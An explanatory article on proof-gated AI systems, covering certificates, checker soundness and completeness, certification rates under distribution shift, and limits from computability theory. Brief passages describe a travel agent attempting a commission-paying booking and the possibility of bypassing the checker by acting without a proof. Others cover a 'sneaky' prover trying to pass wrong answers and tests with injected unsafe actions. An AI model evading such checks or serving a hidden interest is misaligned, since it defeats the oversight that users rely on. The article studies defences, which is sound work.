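# When a Correct AI System Cannot Prove Its Answers Under Distribution Shift

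## Proof-gated systems and what distribution shift does to them

A proof-gated system is an AI system whose answers or actions take effect only if a small trusted program, the *checker*, accepts evidence for them. This evidence is called a *certificate*, and it may be a formal proof or a safety calculation, for example. Users need to trust only the checker, which may be a page of code, so they don't have to examine the large model. But a system can be right and still fail to produce a certificate. This matters most under *distribution shift*, when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those used to train, test or calibrate it.

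*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a small case from arithmetic as its running example, and this case illustrates most of the problem. A system receives the numbers 212 and 159, answers that their greatest common divisor is 53, and sends two integers, 1 and −1, with the answer. The checker computes 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159, gets 53, confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and accepts. These tests are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 53, and 53 is a common divisor. The checker does two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, without having to find the greatest common divisor itself.

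Suppose the system sends 53 with the integers 1 and −2. The sum is −106, so the checker rejects, although 53 is the right answer. Now suppose the system sends the answer 1 with the same two integers. The number 1 divides both inputs, but the sum is again −106, so the checker rejects, and this time the answer is wrong. Someone who sees only the failed sum knows that the answer is uncertified, but not whether it is wrong. (A failed division test would be more informative. For example, 51 does not divide 212, so 51 is certainly wrong. But a checker need not provide this kind of evidence.) With numbers this small, the recipient could check the answer by hand, but the cases of interest are those where the recipient cannot.

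### Soundness and completeness

Two properties of a checker are easy to confuse. *Soundness* means that the checker does not accept wrong answers, or does so only with a small stated probability. *Completeness* means that every correct answer has a certificate that the checker would accept. Amit and colleagues call the checker a verifier, as the proof literature does, and write the two properties as follows. Let F*(x) be the correct answer to input x, and let a prover be anything that supplies certificates.

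- Soundness, with error s: for every prover, every x and every y ≠ F*(x), the checker accepts y with probability at most s.
- Completeness: there exists a prover such that, for every x, the checker accepts F*(x) with probability 1.

For the greatest common divisor, s is zero. Soundness applies to every prover, including one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the checker. Completeness only requires that one ideal prover succeed, and a trained model need not behave like that prover. A checker can therefore be perfectly complete even if the model never produces a certificate that it accepts.

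Both properties hold for each input individually, so they still hold when the distribution of inputs changes, as long as F* stays the same. The *certification rate*, the share of inputs on which the checker accepts the system's answer, is an average over the inputs the system receives, so it can fall when they change. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture on models trained to prove their own answers, Paradise (2026) draws a related contrast between a model's 99% accuracy on test data and a user's question of whether to trust a particular answer. The user can trust an answer whose certificate is accepted, but has only averages to rely on when the certificate is rejected.

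Soundness also covers only the statement that the checker tests. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) separates proving that an output meets a written specification from proving that it is correct about the world, and attempts only the former. In one of its experiments, a checker guarding a sandboxed file system blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The remaining third got through because the written specification did not cover them, so better proof checking would not have stopped them.

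### Proof-carrying code and certifying algorithms

The idea of accepting work from an untrusted source because it comes with a proof predates its use with AI. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a way for a computer to safely run a program from an untrusted source. The host publishes a safety policy. The code producer uses the program and the policy to derive a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy, then proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The host derives the same formula independently and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the host can run the program repeatedly without further checks. If someone tampers with the package in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. Necula used the method for packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system, and they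 ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language then in use.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, already identified generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty. For a program with loops, somebody has to supply statements that stay true on every pass through each loop, and finding them is very hard in general. A simple prover may have to give up on a program that is safe. One of Necula's remedies was to have the producer change the program, for example by adding a test that an array index lies within bounds, so that the prover could establish its safety.

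Certifying algorithms apply the same idea to single answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines them as algorithms that return a witness with each output, which is a certificate that this particular output is correct. Its first example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be split into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. An ordinary program answers yes or no. A certifying program also returns the split if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of links if the answer is no. Such a loop rules out a split because its points would have to alternate between the groups, which is impossible all the way round an odd loop. Either witness is easy to check. Two of the researchers became convinced that widely distributed software libraries should generally work this way because of a bug in one such library,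 in a module that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossings.

McConnell and colleagues note that a rejection can mean a bad answer or merely a bad witness, and they tell the user to distrust the answer in both cases. This does little harm in their setting, because a correctly written certifying algorithm produces a valid witness for every legitimate input. A rejection therefore always indicates a bug, which the programmer can fix. In proof-carrying code, the producer proves each program once, before shipping it, with as much time and human help as the proof requires. A trained model that must certify each answer as it gives it has neither advantage. It finds certificates only some of the time, on inputs nobody chose in advance, so rejections are ordinary events.

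Some recent designs require an AI agent to prove that each action is allowed before taking it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a software travel agent that works under a contract. It may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must attach a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that the step keeps to the contract. A gate determines what the proof must establish and runs the step only if the proof checks. In the paper's example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement to be proved is false and no proof passes the gate. A 900-euro booking at a hotel rated 8 is approved at once. Both decisions are correct, but the gate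 would also block a booking that met every term if the agent could not find a proof.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y in training and in use. They wrote the paper partly to clear up inconsistent vocabulary. One published definition of "covariate shift" required the rule linking inputs to answers to change, while others required it to stay the same. For proof-gated systems, the useful way to classify shifts is by whether the inputs, the rule, or the way the world responds to actions has changed.

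Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift for new inputs under an unchanged rule, where P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons. Amit and colleagues trained their arithmetic model on numbers up to 10,000. If it is given two nine-digit numbers, the definition of a greatest common divisor does not change and integers that would pass the check still exist, but the model may not find them. In that case, the certification rate drops but soundness is unaffected.

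Koomullil's figures suggest how far it can drop. One of the certificates concerns text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare meanings. It is usable only if an embedding changes more when an edit alters the meaning than when it doesn't. This condition held in 98–100% of cases on long paragraphs but in only 20–30% on short queries, though the proofs behind the certificate were equally valid for both. The short queries were adversarial, so some of the gap probably reflects their difficulty rather than their length, but an operator who moved from the long paragraphs to these queries would still lose most of the certificates.

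In concept shift, the rule changes, so P(y|x) changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) points out that credit scoring can suffer from both kinds of shift. Wages may rise across the economy so that applicants look different, or a lender may change its loan policy so that the same applicant should get a different decision. The effect of a rule change on a proof-gated system depends on whether the checker has the new rule. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof, and tax computation is one of its cases. Suppose the tax rate on an income of 50,000 euros rises from 20% to 22%. If the checker has the new rule but the model does not, the model answers 10,000, no proof exists, and the checker correctly rejects the answer. If the checker still has the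 old rule, it accepts the outdated answer of 10,000 and rejects the correct one, 11,000. The more often the model applies the new rule, the more often this checker rejects its answers. Avni and colleagues place the correctness of the specification outside the scope of their method, so the method would not reveal this error.

A classifier only labels its inputs, but for a system that acts, distribution shift can also change what its actions do. A car's certificate might be a calculation that it can stop within the 35 metres of clear road ahead. At 20 metres per second on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the stopping distance v²/2μg is about 29 metres. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it is about 204 metres. If the calculation still assumes dry asphalt, its arithmetic is correct and the checker accepts the certificate, but the car cannot stop in time. If a sensor supplies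 the true coefficient, the certificate rightly fails, and the car still has to do something. Software agents also depend on assumptions about what their actions do. The guarantee that Ciliberto and colleagues prove rests on models of what each tool can do, so if a payment service began to charge a fee beyond what its model allows, the agent could exceed the travel budget even though every proof was valid.

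### After a rejection

The usual first response is to try again. Amit and colleagues suggest generating a fresh answer, and the gate in the travel example returns an error message that the agent can use to repair its proof. Retrying is harmless when the soundness error is zero. Otherwise, each attempt gives a wrong answer another chance of being accepted. With an error of one in a thousand per attempt, a hundred attempts can raise that chance to nearly one in ten. When the system runs out of attempts or time, four responses remain.

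*Refusal* means giving no answer or taking no action. In selective classification, for example, a classifier declines inputs on which its confidence is low. *Fallback* hands control to a simpler system that engineers have already shown to be safe or can check at the time. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture for control software. *Deferral* passes the decision to a human. *Answering without a certificate* lets the output take effect anyway, perhaps with a label marking it uncertified.

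The responses available to a system that cannot certify an answer depend on the setting. Refusal works only if doing nothing is acceptable, as it is when booking a hotel but not when driving a car at speed. Deferral works only if people have time to review the cases they receive. Ciliberto and colleagues reject human approval of every action because, they argue, it defeats much of the purpose of delegating. A gate sends people only the uncertified cases, but distribution shift can multiply those without warning.

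Refusing uncertified answers blocks wrong ones but also discards correct ones, while accepting them lets both through. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly and certifies 600 of its answers, with a soundness error of zero, so every certified answer is correct. Refusing the other 400 blocks 50 wrong answers and discards 350 correct ones. The *uncertified accuracy*, the share of correct answers among those without an accepted certificate, is 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. Now suppose the inputs shift, so that the system answers 700 correctly and certifies 200, all still correct. Refusal now blocks 300 wrong answers and discards 500 correct ones, and uncertified accuracy falls to 62.5%. An operator can see the certification rate fall from 60% to 20%, but can't measure uncertified accuracy without correct answers from another source.

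The error count also understates the harm of accepting uncertified answers when someone gains from a bad one. The agent that wanted the commission could bypass the checker by sending its booking without a proof. An operator can limit this risk by deciding beforehand which outputs must carry a certificate. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes requiring certificates only for selected actions, so the guarantee covers only those actions.

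## Being correct and being able to prove it

The greatest-common-divisor example comes from an experiment in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025). Amit and colleagues measured how often a model was right and how often it could prove its answer. They call a model that can prove its answers *self-proving*. The worst-case guarantee in the title is soundness, and the average-case guarantee is the certification rate.

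### Self-proving models

A self-proving model first gives an answer y to an input x. The checker then questions the model for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the checker sends a query, and the model's reply can depend on everything sent so far. After the last round the checker accepts or rejects. The arithmetic example needs one round and no real query, because the model just sends its two integers. With more rounds, a checker with modest computing power can test much harder claims. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input.

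People write the checker by hand and prove its soundness in advance. It has to use less computation than the ideal prover, since otherwise it could work out the answer itself.

Amit and colleagues define two properties of the model, both relative to a distribution μ of inputs:

- Correctness: the model is α-correct if, for a random x from μ, its answer equals F*(x) with probability at least α.
- Verifiability: this is the probability, for a random x from μ, that the checker accepts the model's own answer after questioning the model. The model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β.

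Verifiability is the certification rate. An operator can measure it by running the checker, without an answer key, and it still puts a floor under correctness. Every answer that the checker accepts is either correct or wrong, and soundness limits the probability of accepting a wrong one to s. Therefore

β ≤ Pr[checker accepts] ≤ Pr[answer is correct] + s,

and the model is correct with probability at least β − s. If the certification rate is 80% and the soundness error is 1%, at least 79% of the answers are correct. The argument works for any distribution, so after a shift the new certification rate still gives a floor, though perhaps a very low one. It gives no useful ceiling. A model that certifies nothing might be right every time.

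A distribution shift could reduce the certification rate from 96% to zero without affecting soundness. Amit and colleagues point out that classical proof theory guarantees nothing about a prover that is almost ideal. For example, a model that always gets one digit of its certificate wrong is very close to the ideal prover but never passes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the distinction between worst-case and average-case guarantees to earlier research on checking AI outputs, by examining whether each guarantee bounds false acceptance for every prover or only an average error over a distribution of tasks.

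Soundness survives a shift in the inputs only because the checker was not trained on data. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that learn from examples to judge step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language. The simplest kind has a low error rate on reasoning that resembles its training data. If a model keeps revising a rejected argument until the checker accepts it, the revised versions may no longer resemble that data, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. For most problems from the training distribution, a stronger kind accepts no faulty reasoning, even when the arguments are new, but its guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar problems. After a shift, a system with a learned checker could therefore start accepting wrong answers, while a system with a hand-written checker whose specification still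 applies would only lose certificates for right ones.

### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of integers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. When they trained it only to give answers, it was right 99.8% of the time. They then tried three methods of teaching it to supply certificates as well.

In *transcript learning*, the model learns by imitation. For each training pair, an ordinary algorithm supplies the right answer and two integers that pass the check, and the model learns to reproduce the whole sequence token by token. This trains the model to match one certificate, although others may be valid. For 212 and 159, the integers −2 and 3 pass just as 1 and −1 do. The probability of matching the example is therefore a lower bound on the certification rate, and raising that probability pushes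 up the certification rate.

*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no example certificates. The model generates an answer and a certificate, and the training program runs the checker on them. The program adjusts the model to make that output more likely only if the checker accepts it. A model whose outputs were never accepted would learn nothing, so the researchers started from one already trained on transcripts, with a certification rate of 40% or 48% (the paper gives both figures). Training took four million iterations and more than a month, compared with 100,000 iterations for transcript learning.

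*Annotated transcript learning* adds the working to the examples. To find the greatest common divisor of 46 and 39, the Euclidean algorithm divides 46 by 39 and gets remainder 7, divides 39 by 7 and gets remainder 4, and continues until it reaches 1. Keeping track of the multiples along the way yields the integers −11 and 13, which satisfy −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The annotated examples include the first few of these steps before the certificate. In use, a simple program strips out the working, so the checker receives only the final integers. Amit and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned only to carry out the number of steps shown in training. Such a model could not certify pairs that need more steps, but every model they trained exceeded that limit.

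| Training method | Correct | Certified | Correct but uncertified | Uncertified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% | 97% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% | 95% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% | 65% |

The last two columns follow from the others, because the soundness error is zero and every certified answer is therefore correct.

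The gap between answering and proving probably exists because the certificate is harder to guess. Many pairs of integers have a small greatest common divisor, often 1. But the integers in the certificate can run into the thousands, and a single wrong digit makes the check fail.

### Missing certificates as evidence of error

When the soundness error is zero, uncertified accuracy is (α − β)/(1 − β), where α is now the exact share of correct answers and β the exact certification rate. After plain transcript learning, the model left 39.7% of its answers uncertified, and 97% of those were correct (38.5 of the 39.7 percentage points). After annotated transcript learning, it left 4.0% uncertified, and 65% of those were correct (2.6 of the 4.0 points). The two models are almost equally accurate overall, but an uncertified answer from the annotated model is far more likely to be wrong.

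A missing certificate is stronger evidence of an error when the model is better at proving its correct answers. No wrong answer has a valid certificate here, so both models leave all their wrong answers uncertified. The model with plain transcripts also fails to certify 39% of its correct answers, and the model with annotated transcripts fails to certify 2.6%. By Bayes' rule, a missing certificate multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.6 for the first model and 38 for the second. This raises the probability of an error from 1.2% to 3% with plain transcripts, and from 1.4% to 35% with annotated ones.

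The 65% figure is rough because it comes from only 40 pairs (4% of a 1,000-pair test), 26 of which had correct answers. Sampling error alone could move it by about 15 points either way, which is still far too little to close the gap with 97%.

Uncertified accuracy also depends on the input distribution, so a figure from before a shift may not apply afterwards. Suppose the annotated model's certification rate falls from 96% to 20% on new kinds of input, leaving 80 of every 100 answers uncertified. Uncertified accuracy is 94% (75 of 80) if the model still answers 95 of the 100 inputs correctly, but 12.5% (10 of 80) if it answers only 30 correctly. Larger integers might have the milder effect, if the model could still identify common divisors but not work out long coefficients. An unfamiliar way of writing the numbers might cause errors in both.

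In both cases, the operator sees a 20% certification rate and can conclude only that between 20% and 100% of the answers are correct. Checking a small random sample of uncertified answers by other means would tell the two cases apart. In a sample of 50, about 47 would be correct in one case and about 6 in the other.

### Certification rates on shifted inputs

No published experiment appears to have measured both correctness and certification rate before and after a shift. Amit and colleagues tested their models only on the training distribution. One of their methods for obtaining training transcripts assumes that the distribution does not shift when the model is used. They stress the need for out-of-distribution tests when a program has constructed the training examples.

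The closest evidence comes from theorem provers, models that write proofs of given statements in Lean. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on altered versions of MiniF2F, a standard set of school-level competition problems. A language model produced five variants of each of the 244 test problems, for example by generalising the statement or changing its numbers, and the researchers kept the two that differed most from each other or from the original wording. Every prover did worse on the variants. With 32 attempts per problem, the success rate fell from 89.8% to 85.0% for the paper's own 32-billion-parameter model and from 88.1% to 83.6% for an earlier model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model fell less, from 86.1% to 83.2%.

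Leang and colleagues suggest that training on similar alterations makes their models more robust. But their larger model had this training and still lost 4.8 points, slightly more than Goedel-Prover's 4.5. They also checked only that the altered statements were well formed, not that they were provable, so some of the proofs the models failed to find may not exist.

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, avoid this problem by rewriting theorems into equivalent forms, so that the truth of the theorem stays the same and a proof of either form can be converted into a proof of the other. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved some theorems nearly every time in one form and almost never in another, after changes as slight as reordering the arguments. These cases are extreme, but leading provers' success rates also differed widely between equivalent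 versions of the same problems across a benchmark the researchers built. They propose dividing the available attempts among several equivalent versions, which improved success without adding attempts. An operator whose system has failed to certify an answer could try this before giving up.

Some provers perform well on new material. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes LeanHammer, a tool that selects useful known theorems, called premises, and then searches for a proof. It did about as well on theorems from outside Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, as on those in it. This comparison counts only theorems that the tool could prove when given the right premises, so it could miss drops in performance caused by something other than premise selection.

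Leang and colleagues measured only modest losses, whereas Koomullil's embedding certificates went from usable in nearly all cases to usable in 20–30% of them. The size of the loss evidently depends on the kind of certificate and shift. The theorem-proving results also do not provide the missing figure for uncertified accuracy, because these provers do not give a separate answer that could be right without a proof.

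### Why a certificate may be missing

Some inputs fall outside any formal specification. *Proof-carrying output*, the framework of Avni and colleagues, illustrates one possible boundary between what is specified and what is not. An authority publishes a rule, and each answer must come with a proof that it complies. Before acting on the answer, the user records in a permanent ledger a cryptographic commitment to the query, rule, answer, proof and time. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and cannot later deny which answer they relied on.

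The framework covers two kinds of rule. The first uses first-order logic with bounded quantification. Such a rule can refer to every item on a particular tax return, for example, but not to every number, and a program can always determine whether it holds. The second uses signal temporal logic, which describes how measurements change over a limited period. It could require a car to slow to a certain speed within two seconds of a warning. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose and do not try to establish that the inputs are authentic. If a taxpayer explains unusual circumstances in a letter, the system may interpret the letter correctly and give the right answer, but the framework cannot certify that interpretation.

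Even a formal specification can contain mistakes. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrects sixteen statements in the original MiniF2F collection that were impossible to prove as written, so provers had failed on them because of errors in the benchmark. After the corrections, every prover tested could solve some of them.

Some correct answers have no certificate that a trusted system could accept. In many other cases, a proof exists but the prover fails to find it. PutnamBench contains 672 university-level competition problems. The larger model of Leang and colleagues proved 48 of them with 32 attempts per problem and 93 with 2,048 attempts. An earlier closed system, Seed Prover, had solved 331, so it found proofs for at least 238 of the problems that the open model missed.

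A proof attempt may fail for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics. When Leang and colleagues examined rejected proofs while preparing their training data, they found errors such as references to nonexistent theorems and confusion between integers and natural numbers. LeanHammer fails on some problems because it cannot translate certain features of Lean's logic into the simpler logic it uses for search.

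A solver can also run out of time. For image classifiers, a common aim is to prove that no small change to an image's pixels alters the label the network gives it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between solvers that look for such proofs or for counterexamples. The winning solver settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Some of the problems came from a larger trial, in which the same solver had 1,000 seconds per check and timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks.

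Time-outs were more common on some networks than others, and on one they affected 14.3% of the checks. That network labelled 85.4% of the images correctly, and the solver certified 60.3% as both correctly labelled and stable under small changes. Time-outs account for at most 14 points of this 25-point gap. For the rest, the solver found a small change that altered the label. A car that needs a certificate before it brakes cannot wait 1,000 seconds, and a solver with less time would probably time out much more often.

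The solvers' verdicts are not yet full certificates, because users have to trust a large and complicated program. Eight of the thirteen programs in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

What an operator can infer from a missing certificate depends on why it is missing. If no specification covers an input, the system cannot certify any answer, so the missing certificate is not evidence of error. If a prover that usually succeeds has failed on a familiar type of input, an error is more likely. A counterexample proves that the claim is false. If the certification rate falls, an operator who has recorded these outcomes separately, instead of logging them all as rejections, will have a better idea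 of why.

### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

The arithmetic models lost about one percentage point of accuracy by learning to certify their answers. The loss can be much larger on other tasks. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics to be both correct and easy to check. It reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the *legibility tax*.

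They had trained the model through a *prover-verifier game*. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model learns to convince it of right answers, and also plays a "sneaky" role, trying to pass off wrong ones, so that the verifier becomes harder to fool. The larger model has to both solve the problem and present the solution in a checkable form.

Kim and Lee propose separating the two tasks. They first train a solver only to get the answers right. They then leave it unchanged and train a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answers. They prove that at an equilibrium of this new game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of the translator's correct solutions and no wrong ones. In their test on 1,024 problems, the solver alone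 was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with the translator 56.9%, and a model trained in the ordinary game 22.3%.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of separation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game gave its model no chance to reason before writing the checkable solution, and that this may have caused part of the loss. They used small models and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to follow. Their verifier is also a trained model. The theorem describes the verifier at equilibrium, so it does not guarantee that the one they trained would reject wrong answers on unfamiliar problems.

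A translator could also work with a hand-written checker, which would restore the guarantee of soundness. But the translator could not certify every correct solution, and a system that refuses uncertified answers would still discard the rest. After a shift, the solver might remain accurate on inputs the translator can no longer handle. Uncertified accuracy would then be high, and the operator could retrain the translator without changing the solver's answers.

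## Correct answers that a trusted system can never give

A better prover may find a certificate that another prover missed, but for some tasks no improvement in the prover is enough. Two results from the 1930s explain why. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and that such a system cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

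### Safe programs without certificates

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies Turing's result to a gatekeeper that decides which of an AI agent's programs may run. Suppose a program must never perform some forbidden operation. A violation is easy to certify. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program performs the operation, and the checker runs the program for that long. Safety is harder to certify, because a thousand steps without a violation do not rule out one on the next step.

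No checker for this rule can be both sound and complete. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then performs the forbidden operation if the computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation never halts. If every safe program had a certificate, anyone could find out whether the computation halts by running it while also searching for a certificate of safety, because one of the two would eventually succeed. Turing proved that no such method exists, so some correct answers here have no certificate, whereas every correct answer about greatest common divisors has one.

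Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given sound checker cannot approve. The program searches every possible certificate for one that the checker would accept as proof of the program's safety, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker accepts no such certificate, because accepting one would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. The program consists of the checker's code plus a fixed amount of additional code, which was less than 950 characters in Pérez-Acle's four test cases.

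### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related limit for AI systems in general, whether or not they supply certificates. It uses three definitions:

- Accuracy: the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may refuse. A randomised system must have no chance at all of answering wrongly.
- Trust: a group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs or on testing, and they may be mistaken.
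- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance of the task, the system has at least some chance of solving it. A single instance that a person can easily solve and the system never can is enough to disqualify the system.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. Their theorem covers a proof-gated system that judges programs, provided its checker has zero soundness error, its specification is correct, and the system refuses to answer whenever it lacks a certificate. Such a system is accurate, and its users trust it because they trust the checker.

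The main task in the paper is to judge whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. The system can answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, the system is deterministic and always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops at once. The argument goes as follows:

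1. If the system answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be wrong.
2. An accurate system therefore does not give this answer.
3. The program then stops, so it is well-behaved.
4. "Not well-behaved" would also be a wrong answer, which leaves the system only "don't know".
5. A person who assumes that the system is accurate can follow this reasoning and so prove that the program is well-behaved.

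Only the last step of the argument relies on trusting the system. Someone who doubts the system's accuracy can conclude only that the program halts *if* the system is accurate. The system could follow the same reasoning, but it could not answer that the program halts, because the program would then loop and make the answer false. In a proof-gated system, the underlying model might propose the right answer, but a sound checker would still have to reject any certificate that came with it.

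In this simplest case, a person can also find the answer without trusting the system, by running the program and seeing it stop. The system cannot do this, because the program's run includes the system's entire run plus a few more steps.

In the general version of the proof, the program takes two inputs, another program and a supposed record of the system's work on it. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", the program runs the other program on the same two inputs and adds a word to its output. Otherwise it returns zero. An accurate system approves only programs that always halt, so this program always halts too. But the system can never approve it, because someone could then give the program its own code and the record of that approval, and it would call itself without end. No finite number of test runs can show that the program halts on every input, so the person's short proof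 now depends on trusting that the system is accurate.

The difficulty remains even with a time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that halts if the system answers that the program won't halt within T steps, and otherwise loops forever. If the system gave this answer early, the program would halt within T steps and the answer would be wrong. So an accurate system must run for nearly T steps or refuse to answer. A person who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt within T steps, even if T is a trillion.

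Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that the system never be wrong. They call a system *calibrated* if its chance of answering "halts" for a program, when nonzero, is within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. The same must hold for "does not halt", and the system may always refuse to answer. They build a randomised program that runs the system on the program's own code many times to estimate how often it answers "halts". The program loops if the estimate is above one half and stops if it is below. Any nonzero chance of answering "halts" would then differ from the program's actual probability of halting by more than 0.25. A calibrated system that always finishes therefore never answers "halts" for this program, even though the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

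The theorem makes the stronger claim that the system always refuses. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because the tolerance of 0.25 would also let the system answer "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time. The definition also requires the probabilities to match for each program separately, which is stricter than ordinary calibration, where predictions are compared with outcomes on average over many cases.

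### Where the human advantage comes from

The hard program contains the code of the system that fails on it, so a different system may judge it correctly. Developers could train a successor to recognise it. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that the successor would have its own hard program, but the theorem does not provide any one problem that no trusted system can solve.

The advantage does not depend on being human. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could give the same proof, and a person in the first system's position could not. For example, suppose a program gives Alice one minute to type whether it will halt, then loops forever if she types "yes" and halts otherwise. Alice cannot truthfully type "yes", but a bystander who assumes she is truthful can prove that the program will halt. If she types "yes" anyway, the bystander's assumption is false and the program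 loops forever.

Philosophers have long debated a more ambitious argument of this kind. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, machines and Gödel* that for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that people can see is true, and concluded that minds are essentially different from machines. Roger Penrose's later version, set out in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, begins by supposing that a formal system captures all of a person's reasoning. The person knows that this reasoning is sound, and so knows that the system is sound, even with the supposition added. The person can then see that a statement is true even though the enlarged system cannot prove it.

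A central objection to the anti-mechanist argument is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, rejects both versions of the argument and, following Gödel, argues that the incompleteness theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine.

Panigrahy and Sharan limit their claim to systems that are accurate and that people assume to be accurate, and say they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system. Lucas's argument requires people to know that the machine is consistent, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan make the corresponding assumption a premise and call it trust. This protects their theorem from the usual objection to Lucas's argument, but the theorem gives no reason to think that people reason better than AI systems in general. An outside observer can answer one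 question about the system by assuming something that the system cannot safely act on.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, also argue that a trustworthy AI system must sometimes answer "I don't know". They define *consistent reasoning* as answering a problem correctly however it is described. Their introductory examples are everyday paraphrases, such as two ways of asking whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. But their theorems concern three standard kinds of optimisation problem in which each number is given as a computer program that calculates it to any desired precision. Many programs can describe the same number, so the same problem can be described in many ways.

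In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, in the shortest total time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, or to divide the dose in any way if the rates are equal. Suppose the programs that compute the two rates both give 0.5 to a thousand decimal places. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at a later digit, and a system that has to answer must stop checking at some point. Someone with access to the system's code can write programs that run the system, wait for its answer, and then change a later digit to make that answer wrong.

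For infinitely many sets of such problems, with an error of at most 0.1 allowed, Bastounis and colleagues prove the following:

- If each problem has one fixed description, some system solves them all. On other descriptions it may never finish, but it never gives a wrong answer.
- Any system that accepts every description will answer wrongly or never finish on infinitely many of them.
- If a system always gives plausible answers, no program that always finishes can correctly tell in every case whether the answer was wrong, even with access to a correct solution.
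- A system can be right on one description of every problem although the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove that one of its answers is right. (This result assumes that the axioms do not prove certain false statements, such as that a program halts when it doesn't.)
- A system with a time limit can always return either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". Given enough time, it will solve every problem that has only one solution.

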